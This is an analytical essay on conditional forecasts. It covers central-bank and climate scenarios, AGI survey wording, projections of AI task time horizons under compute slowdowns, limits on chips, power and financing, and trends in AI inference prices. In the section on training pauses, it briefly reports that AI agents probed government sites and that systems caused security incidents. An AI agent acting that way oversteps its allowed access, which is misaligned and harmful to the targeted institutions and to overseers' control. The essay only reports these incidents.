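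The central projection is conditional on the market's paths for interest rates and energy prices, but the width of the fan around it comes from forecast errors since 2004, which already reflect past surprises in both drivers. The Bank excludes errors made during the pandemic, so the 90% range also assumes that nothing comparable happens again.

### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

The Bank doesn't attach probabilities to its scenarios, and Taylor suggests adding some guidance. When a forecaster publishes three scenarios, people tend to assume the middle one is the most likely. In April the middle scenario was B, but a baseline built in the Bank's usual way would have combined Scenario A's energy prices with stronger effects on wages and other prices. Scenario C was much less likely than the other two. Bank staff had set its energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile of the distribution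 implied by options prices, so there was only about a 5% chance of prices that high or higher.

Climate researchers argued over this question in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, had published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and had declined to say how likely they were. Projections based on them gave warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100.

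Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001). Officials deciding how much to spend on preventing dangerous warming need to know how likely it is. If the experts who built the scenarios won't estimate that, he argued, people who know less will. One of them might treat every value between 1.4 and 5.8 °C as equally likely and get an 18% chance of more than 5 °C of warming. Another might assume that the probability peaks in the middle of the range and falls in a straight line to zero at both ends, and get 7%.

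Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences can rest on repeated measurements, but that emissions depend on social and political choices that happen only once. Experts who assigned probabilities to those choices would be presenting opinion as knowledge, and readers would think the future less uncertain than it is. The argument is strongest when the readers are the people making the choices. If experts told governments that strict climate policy had a 10% chance of being adopted, governments might treat their own inaction as outside their control.

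Researchers soon tried to supply the missing probabilities. In *Interpretation of high projections for global-mean warming* (2001), Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9 °C. Equal weighting is also a judgment, and it makes the result depend on how many high and low scenarios happen to be in the set. Adrian Raftery and colleagues used no scenarios in *Less than 2 °C warming by 2100 unlikely* (2017). They forecast population, income per person and emissions per unit of income from past data, and found a median warming of 3.2 °C and a 5% chance of staying below 2 °C. Because the data reflected past climate policies, the forecast gives little weight to a sharp change in policy.

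Scenarios without probabilities also caused the trouble Schneider had predicted. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters describe one case in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020). Researchers had designed a later high-emissions scenario, RCP8.5, to explore an unlikely and dangerous future. Many studies and news reports then presented it as the expected result of doing nothing more about emissions.

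Schneider's argument for assigning probabilities is stronger for drivers outside the readers' control, such as an oil shock or the pace of a technology. Readers will weight those scenarios anyway, and the forecaster's rough probabilities are likely to be better than theirs. Grübler and Nakicenovic are right to oppose probabilities for decisions the readers have yet to make. A forecaster can follow both arguments by giving separate results for each decision and assigning probabilities to everything else. Those probabilities should apply to bands of futures, because an exact path, like a hard condition, has practically no chance of coming true.

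### Scoring a forecast whose condition failed

Forecasting contests and prediction markets usually cancel a conditional forecast if its condition fails, so a forecaster can attach a bold forecast to an unlikely condition with little risk of being shown wrong. Strictly speaking, a forecast with a hard condition is never scored, because the condition requires the driver to follow an exact path and no driver does.

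A vague condition causes similar trouble. The Bank of England's February 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* called its central projection a reasonable baseline if neither of two risks, persistent inflation and weak demand, materialised "to a meaningful degree". The Bank put no number on "meaningful", so nobody could say exactly when the condition had failed. An energy shock, which was neither of the two risks, then threw the projection off. Inflation in April was 2.8%, against a forecast of 2.0%, and Taylor attributes almost all of the difference to energy.

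One remedy is to score the condition along with the forecast. If the author gives the trend a 60% chance of holding, and the event an 80% chance if the trend holds and a 30% chance if it fails, her estimates imply a probability for each of the four combinations of trend and event.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Trend holds | 48% | 12% |
| Trend fails | 12% | 28% |

One of the four must occur, so she is always scored on the probability she gave the one that does. If she had given the trend a 95% chance of holding and it failed, her score would be worse.

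She can also publish results for several paths, so one is likely to be close to what happens. For the 2030 forecast, the same model gives the following ranges.

| Yearly growth in computing power | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | Just under one month | Four working days to four and a half months |
| Threefold | Just under four months | Three weeks to 18 months |
| Fourfold | Ten months | Two months to four years |
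| Fivefold | 21 months | Four months to almost nine years |

A table like this lets anyone check the forecast later against the row for the growth that occurred. Suppose computing power grows threefold a year and the time horizon reaches one month. That falls outside the analyst's published range for fourfold growth, two months to four years, but inside her range for threefold growth. She misjudged how fast computing power would grow but was right about its effect. If the time horizon reached three years instead, her published range would look successful, but only because her error about growth and her model's error about its effect cancelled out. The model had given such a result only a small chance at threefold growth.

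The Bank's November projections offer less protection of this kind. They cover two paths for energy prices but only one for interest rates, so if Bank Rate departs from the market's path, the condition no longer holds for any of the three projections.

If the author published only one path, anyone with the model can rerun it using the driver's actual values. The Bank did this with its August 2021 forecast, which had badly underestimated inflation in late 2022. Taylor reports that actual energy prices and other global factors explain much of the error. He thinks it is strange to call the forecast a failure, because nobody could have known those prices in advance.

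His defence works for the model but not for the whole forecast. People who relied on the forecast wanted to know what inflation might be, so the range should have allowed for surprises in energy prices. The exercise also went beyond rerunning the August 2021 model. Part of the explanation is an extra effect of global export prices that Bank staff estimated afterwards by examining what had happened to inflation.

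Outsiders often can't rerun a central bank's model. Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright dealt with this in *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts* (2008), where they correct each published forecast for the difference between the assumed and the actual interest rate before testing it. In the straight-line case, the corrected forecast is

published forecast + *b* × (actual driver − assumed driver)

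The correction is only as good as the estimate of *b*, the outcome's sensitivity to the driver. An author who publishes her estimate in advance won't be tempted to choose a flattering one later. Even then, the corrected forecast may differ from the one she would have published had she known the driver's path, as the Wharton and OBE forecasts showed.

Comparing a forecast with its rivals avoids the problem of the condition, because the rival forecasters faced the same unknown future. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) makes this comparison and finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite the large errors of recent years. A forecaster who does no worse than others on such a test may still have given too narrow a range.

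### How conditions disappear in retelling

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains a good example of a conditional forecast. The institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median answer for when this would happen, if it happened at all, was 2050.

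The condition is in the text, but the heading above it gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Anyone who reads only the heading will think the typical expert sees a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. Multiplying that chance by the 80% gives a lower figure.

| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Approximate overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
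| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, if the overall chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. Dropping the condition makes the median about seven years later.

The overall chances are approximate partly because multiplying a panel's median answers doesn't always give the median of its members' overall chances. For example, three experts might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 90%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 50%, 20% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own overall chances are 25%, 16% and 81%, with a median of 25%. Calculating the difference for the real panel would require the individual answers.

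People who repeat a forecast also tend to leave out how the question defined the event. The experts predicted when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which may not be when it first exists. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute previously revised its first report on the panel after an error involving the framing of a survey question.

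Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says that if the trend in time horizons holds, AI systems could be capable in 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks. Without the "if" clause, this becomes an unconditional prediction. How much that matters depends on how far the claim relies on the trend. Starting from METR's estimate of 12 hours for February 2026, a doubling every four months would bring the time horizon to about 14 working weeks by the end of 2027. At half that growth rate, it would still reach two weeks. The claim could therefore hold even if the trend slowed considerably. However, METR's starting estimate is uncertain, and from the bottom of its confidence interval, five hours, the slower rate would give less than one week.

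A condition is more likely to survive retelling if it shares a sentence with the numbers. Using the soft condition and the inputs from her simulation, the analyst could write:

> "I think there is about a 50% chance that the computing power used to train AI systems will grow three- to fivefold a year until the end of 2030. If it does, there is a 90% chance that AI systems' time horizon on software tasks at that point will be between six working weeks and four and a half working years. If I also allow for faster or slower growth, my 90% range is three working weeks to 11 working years."

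## Projections that assume compute keeps growing

The analyst assumed that training compute would keep growing fourfold a year, a little slower than the latest estimate. According to *Trends in AI*, a page that the research organisation Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold a year, which compounds to between 256-fold and 1,296-fold growth over four years.

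The interval covers only error in measuring the past rate, which is itself less certain than it looks. Epoch AI estimates growth of about 4.2-fold a year when it uses data from 2018 onwards. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but Epoch AI has little data on closed models released since early 2025. A projection made in late 2026 therefore has to estimate current compute before it can project future growth.

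Growth in training compute has probably slowed before. Epoch AI found that the largest training runs grew more slowly once they passed about 10²² FLOP, perhaps because developers then needed large dedicated clusters of chips, though it isn't confident in that explanation. The slowdown looks larger if the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two unusual game-playing systems that make growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

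### Spending, chips and the length of training runs

Developers can use more compute by spending more or by getting more computation for each dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training the largest models rises 3.5-fold a year. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying these rates implies that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the measured rate. Spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

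The same growth can also be divided into physical parts. Epoch AI estimated them from models released since 2018.

| Part | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Approximate share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | Two fifths |
| Length of training run | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | A third |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | A quarter |

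The three rates multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2 measured directly, because some models lack data on one or more of the parts.

Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. If a developer wants a model finished by a certain date, a longer run leaves more time for computing but has to start earlier, with slower chips and worse algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the effective compute of a run of length *L* is proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, *g* is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, about 8.6 months.

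Epoch AI uses the same rates and gets the same figure, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Since 2020, run lengths have grown about 1.4-fold a year. At that pace they will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If run lengths then stop growing and nothing else changes, growth in training compute falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, but that would cost more.

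### From compute growth to time horizon growth

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker worked out what such a slowdown would do to AI capabilities in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model starts from the assumption that the time horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

Here *C* is training compute, *A* is the accumulated gain from better algorithms, and *F* is some smooth function. If training compute rises by 1%, the time horizon rises by ε%, where ε is called the elasticity. A 1% improvement in algorithms has the same effect, so

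growth rate of *Y* = ε × (growth rate of *C* + growth rate of *A*)

Better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute of their own, *E*. The model borrows a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

rate of change of *A* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ/*A*^β. The growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*, because faster growth lowers this ratio and slows progress, while slower growth raises it and speeds progress up. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the growth rate of *A* moves halfway to this steady rate within months.

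If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the equations combine into

growth rate of *Y* = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the multiplier ε × (1 + λ/β) must have been constant over those years. A forecaster can calculate it by dividing the past growth rate of the time horizon by that of compute. If the multiplier stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

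The claim that slower compute growth would slow the growth of the time horizon rests on the equations, because two parallel trends can't show that one causes the other. The same is true of production and costs on the experience curve.

The equations also leave out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues add them using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff has grown 1.6-fold a year, and find that halving compute growth then cuts time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference disappears if the company slows its hiring along with its compute purchases.

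### The test on Llama and Qwen

If ε is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute among models built with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes. They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

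Whitfill and colleagues fitted lines to 30 data points, giving each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level but the same slope. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation within these groups. The trend levelled off slightly for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the ratio of data to model size varied, whereas it was probably closer to constant among the models METR had measured. They therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training loss, a measure of prediction error. This raised the share of variation explained to 94.9%.

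The adjusted slope is about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long if algorithms stay the same. The line fits reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. But Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive, because it comes from only two model families and still shows some levelling off. The 30 points also include the same models tested on several benchmarks, so they carry less information than 30 separate models would.

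A more serious gap is that the test holds algorithms fixed. It supports the link between training compute and the time horizon, but it can't show whether a shortage of compute would slow research on algorithms. In the model, that research accounts for about half of the growth in effective compute.

### What a slowdown does to the dates

Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's spending on research compute from 2018 to 2025, then used the company's own forecast to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. In their projections, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and then slows. After 2030, it grows at the rate forecast for 2029–30.

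| Milestone | If the compute trend continues | With the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 2029 | 2033 |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | – | Seven years later than the trend |

The delay is longer at 80% reliability because AI systems would reach that milestone later even without a slowdown. If growth falls to a fraction *f* of its old rate, each remaining year of progress takes 1/*f* years. At half the old rate, a milestone one year away when the slowdown began arrives a year late, and one four years away arrives four years late.

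For a slowdown that begins around 2028 to move a date from 2029 to 2033, compute growth must fall to roughly a quarter of its old rate. The 2033 date therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's expected spending in 2029 and 2030, extended for several more years. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative.

In a sensitivity test that assumes the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data continues, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven. The fit improves slightly, to an R² of 0.972, but the available data can hardly distinguish between a straight line and a curve that levels off.

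### If AI speeds up its own research

All these delay estimates are based on the assumption that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. Under this assumption, AI systems that do the work of researchers can't speed up that progress beyond what compute allows, which rules out a software-only singularity. Without the assumption, the proportional rule fails, and a compute slowdown could cause much shorter delays.

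A model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows how different the result can be. It measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates coding, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress depends on research compute, but better AI also makes that compute more productive, so research at 1 goes ten times as fast as at 0 with the same compute. In the model, compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so compute growth alone doubles the pace once a year.

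In this model, the first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. The middle column of the table shows the solutions to the model's equation for slower compute growth. The last column applies the proportional rule to the same 18-month starting figure.

| Compute growth | Time to the top, with AI speeding up research | Time under the proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
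| Doubles every six months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | 22 months | 36 months |
| None | 31 months | Never |

The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, so the table can't show which column is closer to the truth, and there is little other evidence. METR (2026) thinks time horizons will probably grow faster than exponentially eventually, but says there is little data on how much faster. METR also tentatively finds that AI use in research explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which is a reason to give the middle column some weight.

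### How OpenAI's spending plans moved during 2026

The path that Whitfill and colleagues borrowed from OpenAI soon changed. In February 2026, a source told Reuters that the company was aiming to spend roughly $600 billion on compute through 2030 (*OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO*, Reuters report in Business Standard, 2026). That was a retreat from the $1.4 trillion that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier said OpenAI would commit to 30 gigawatts of computing capacity.

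Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported that the figure had risen to $750 billion by late July. In September, the Financial Times described a July presentation that put spending from 2026 to 2030 at about $856 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that the February figure covered compute, while the $856 billion figure covered compute and infrastructure, so part of the increase may come from a wider definition. A wider definition may also explain part of the difference between $750 billion and $856 billion, since both figures date from July.

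A later estimate of $614 billion by 2030 is back near the first figure. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, reached it by adding up OpenAI's disclosed computing contracts, according to 杨 (2026) in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, on the Chinese news site DoNews. His total assumes that every contract runs on schedule, so delays or cancellations would lower it, and new contracts would raise it.

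Despite their size, these revisions affect the forecast less than a change in the growth rate would. Having 43% more research compute at every date, the difference between $600 billion and $856 billion, would give OpenAI about half a doubling. With the analyst's multiplier of 0.86 and a time horizon that doubles every seven months, each milestone would arrive about three months sooner.

The timing of the spending matters more than the total. *HEY, BIG SPENDER*, an Instapundit blog post and so a weak source, quotes a press report that puts OpenAI's projected spending on research compute alone at about $25 billion in 2026, $121 billion in 2028, slightly more in 2029 and less in 2030. SiliconANGLE (2026) also reports the $121 billion figure. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, OpenAI's research compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year until 2028. Once spending stopped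 rising, research compute would grow no more than about 1.5-fold a year, a quarter of today's rate on a logarithmic scale. The later total of $856 billion could mean that OpenAI no longer plans this slowdown, or only that it expects to spend more on serving customers.

### Limits on chips, power and money

The largest AI companies have been able to increase their computing capacity faster than the world's supply of chips has grown because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The world's total roughly tripled in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20% of it at the end of the year.

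Suppose the two companies have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. Their share then doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as total supply, unless the industry more than doubles its investment every year. Epoch AI doubts that this is feasible unless economic growth accelerates dramatically, since annual investment is already approaching $1 trillion. Without that investment, it expects compute growth to slow rather than stop, because even constant investment would keep adding chips.

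Supply may already be growing more slowly than this example assumes. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (which joins memory and processor) held back chip production in 2025, but the processors themselves did not. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts memory at 63% of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52% in early 2024.

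Power is a slower-moving limit on compute. The power needs of the largest AI supercomputers have doubled every year, and on that trend the leading one would need 9 gigawatts in 2030, according to a research summary on Human Progress. Data centres of one gigawatt take about two years to build, so most of the large sites that will open before the end of 2028 must already be under construction or close to it. Meta's Hyperion site, for example, should have about two and a half times the computing capacity of today's largest data centre by January 2028. Forecasters can therefore use a fairly narrow range for compute over the next two years, but the range should widen quickly after that.

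Opinions on whether financing would limit compute changed within months. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit. It cited nearly $50 billion that investors had lent for an expansion Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. But Broadcom, which profits when Anthropic installs more of these chips, guaranteed $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest part of the debt and 8.5% on a part that ranked lower for repayment and had no Broadcom guarantee.

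By December, OpenAI was on track to spend $45 billion more than it took in during 2026 (CNA, *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*, 2026). That is about 80% above its forecast (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026). The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion (*OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties*, 2026). OpenAI still had more than $100 billion in cash and expected its revenue to triple in 2027. The $122 billion it raised in March could run out in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware (*OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*).

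Compute may also grow at different rates at different companies. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A forecast of the best AI system in the world should track the compute of whichever company is ahead, so trouble at OpenAI alone would delay that system less than a shortage of memory chips, which would affect every company.

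### Pauses by choice

Developers can also depart from the assumed trend by choosing to pause training. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

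Pauses of this length hardly affect a forecast for 2030. Companies keep building data centres during a pause, so a company that resumes training can use the chips that arrived while it was stopped. OpenAI also soon had a newer model ready. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

A pause of a year or more would affect the forecast, and its probability depends on the outcome being forecast. These companies stopped because their systems had become capable enough to cause security incidents. If faster progress makes a long pause more likely, the fastest outcomes are less probable than they appear in a simulation that treats compute growth as independent of progress. Records of chip sales or spending contain no information about this link, so a forecaster has to estimate it by judgment.

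### One date as a full range

METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 can serve as the starting point. A working month is about 167 hours, or 14 times as long, which takes 3.8 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, AI systems would reach one-month tasks in April 2028. (This is earlier than the 2029 date from Whitfill and colleagues because it starts from a newer and higher measurement.)

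Now suppose compute growth may slow from January 2027 and the proportional rule holds. The probabilities in the table are illustrative. The last column repeats the calculation for tasks that take one working year, which are 7.4 doublings away.

| Compute growth from 2027, relative to trend | Illustrative probability | Doubling time | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50% | 7 months | April 2028 | May 2030 |
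| Three quarters | 30% | 9.3 months | September 2028 | July 2031 |
| Half | 20% | 14 months | August 2029 | October 2033 |

Each date also needs a margin of error. METR's confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the starting point corresponds to a standard deviation of about one doubling, which is a reasonable minimum. Weighting the three paths by their probabilities then gives these results for one-month tasks.

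| | Compute stays on trend | All three paths |
|---|---|---|
| Middle date | April 2028 | July 2028 |
| 90% range | May 2027 to April 2029 | May 2027 to June 2030 |
| Chance by April 2028 | 50% | 36% |

The middle date moves by only three months, but the upper limit moves by 14 months. The range that assumes the trend continues has about a 74% chance of containing the outcome, rather than 90%. The effect is much larger for one-year tasks, which are delayed by more than three years if compute grows at half the rate.

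The mixture still leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own research without more compute, and uncertainty about the seven-month doubling time. Either could bring the dates forward. With a doubling time of four months, which is closer to recent estimates, the trend date for one-month tasks would be May 2027. That is 11 months earlier, a shift about twice as large as the delay from compute growing at three quarters of its trend.

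## Projections that assume prices keep falling

Cheaper computation and better algorithms also lower the cost of what AI systems can already do, and many projections assume that this cost will keep falling. If an AI system does a task for $100 today and prices fall tenfold a year, the task will cost $1 in two years. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the high cost of running the newest models may not be a lasting burden, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls rapidly.

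The yearly fall in price is the assumed path, and small differences in it compound quickly.

| Yearly fall in price | Fall over three years | Cost of a $100 task after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 125-fold | 80 cents |
| 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 10 cents |
| 50-fold | 125,000-fold | Less than a tenth of a cent |

All three rates come from published measurements of AI prices. They differ so much partly because "the price of AI" can mean several things. Companies charge for AI models by the token, a chunk of text that is usually a few letters or a short word. An analyst can track the list price of a token, the price of a token from the cheapest model that reaches a fixed benchmark score, the cost of completing a task, or the cost of an operation on the hardware.

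The price per token and the cost of a task can move in opposite directions, because the cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. If a new model's tokens cost half as much but it uses ten times as many to reason through a problem, the task costs five times as much.

### How fast prices have fallen

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI measured how fast the price per token fell at fixed performance on six benchmarks. Each time a model set a record, they used its score as a threshold, identified the successively cheaper models that matched or beat it, and fitted a trend to their prices. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and threshold, with a median of 50-fold. With only the data from January 2024 onward, the median was 200-fold.

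Each trend is fitted to a handful of models. The trend for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, uses six. The price of reaching that score fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024, or about 27-fold a year. The fitted line falls 40-fold a year because it starts at $53 and ends at $0.08.

The fitting method can matter even more. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, a LessWrong post, uses three methods to fit the same data on the cost of reaching fixed scores on a coding benchmark. Ordinary regression, which treats the scatter as variation in cost, gives a halving time of 2.43 months, or a 31-fold fall per year. Treating the scatter as variation in dates gives 1.03 months, or 3,200-fold per year, and a compromise between the two gives 1.41 months, or 365-fold per year.

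In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, including all the tokens a model uses. They collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025, kept the models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score, and estimated that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. Over the same period, the cost of running the best model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned at greater length.

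A newer Epoch AI report, *The Plunging Price of Thought* by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, also counts the tokens used. The report finds that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower fall. Zhu estimated each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks, then used a regression to compare the list prices of equally capable models in different months. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token for a given capability fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. Other reasonable ways of handling error in the capability estimates, with and without six suspect benchmarks, give falls of 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold a year.

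Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but the results depended on the time window. One series fell and two rose, with margins of error so wide that the true trend in any of them could run the other way. The main problem is that Zhu had token counts from only one date in the summer of 2026 and had to apply them to every earlier month. The latest version of the paper withdraws the first version's per-task result.

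| Study | Price measured | Period | Fall per year | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Token, at a fixed score | 2021 to early 2025 | 50-fold (median) | Not given for the median |
| Emberson and Roodman | Benchmark question, at a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold | Not given in press accounts |
| Gundlach and colleagues, AIME | Benchmark run, at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 (90%) |
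| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | Benchmark run, at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 (90%) |
| Zhu | Token, at a given capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold | 1.1 to 2.4 (95%) |

The highest rate in the table is 30 times the lowest, and over three years the difference compounds to a factor of about 27,000. The margin of error for GPQA Diamond compounds to a factor of only about 100. As with the data window for time horizons, most of the uncertainty therefore lies in the choice of trend. Only the margin for SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, is comparable to the gap between studies. Gundlach and colleagues had only 13 data points for it and estimated a 4.7-fold annual fall in price, with a 90% interval from 0.7 to 32, so the data are compatible with rising prices.

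### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the gap comes from which models each study compares. Epoch AI follows only the cheapest model above a threshold, while Zhu's index covers every model with known prices and benchmark scores. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, a version of Zhu's index falls 7-fold a year, or 21-fold if heavily used models count for more. The choice of models doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because the price fell only 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year when Zhu followed just the cheapest sufficiently capable model.

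Token use explains another part of the gap between the estimates. Epoch AI left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their price per token understates what they cost to use. Gundlach and colleagues included these models and counted the extra tokens, which they give as one reason their estimate is lower. For the models Epoch AI studied, it found that cost per benchmark run fell about as fast as price per token, with the largest difference being 200-fold against 400-fold a year.

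How fast costs fall also depends on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Emberson and Roodman find that the decline also slows as a capability ages. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that costs fall 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when a score is first reached and 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later.

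A projection that assumes prices fall 13-fold every year would miss this slowdown. Suppose the quarterly percentage fall in price shrinks steadily on a logarithmic scale over a capability's first two years, then stays at 32%. Over the next three years, the price of a capability that is new today would fall about 1,600-fold, but the price of one that is already two years old would fall only about 100-fold.

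The effect of the time window is less certain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Epoch AI's estimate is higher partly because it includes the technology's earliest years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. But when Epoch AI removed the early years, its median rose, which is evidence against this explanation. Prices also fall in steps, as new models arrive. Half of the total fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

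Benchmark scores can exaggerate a fall in price if developers train cheap models on the test questions. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the estimated capability gaps between them. In the version of the index that treats capability estimates as accurate, the estimated yearly fall in price shrank from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold.

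The right trend for a projection depends on how the buyer chooses models. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model benefits from the fall in price at fixed performance. A buyer who stays with one model sees little change, since existing models' list prices fell only about 7% a year, according to Zhu. A buyer who always uses the best model available should expect to pay more each year if the trend that Gundlach and colleagues found continues.

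### Hardware, efficiency and margins

The price of a task has three parts:

price per task = hardware cost per operation × operations per task × (price ÷ cost)

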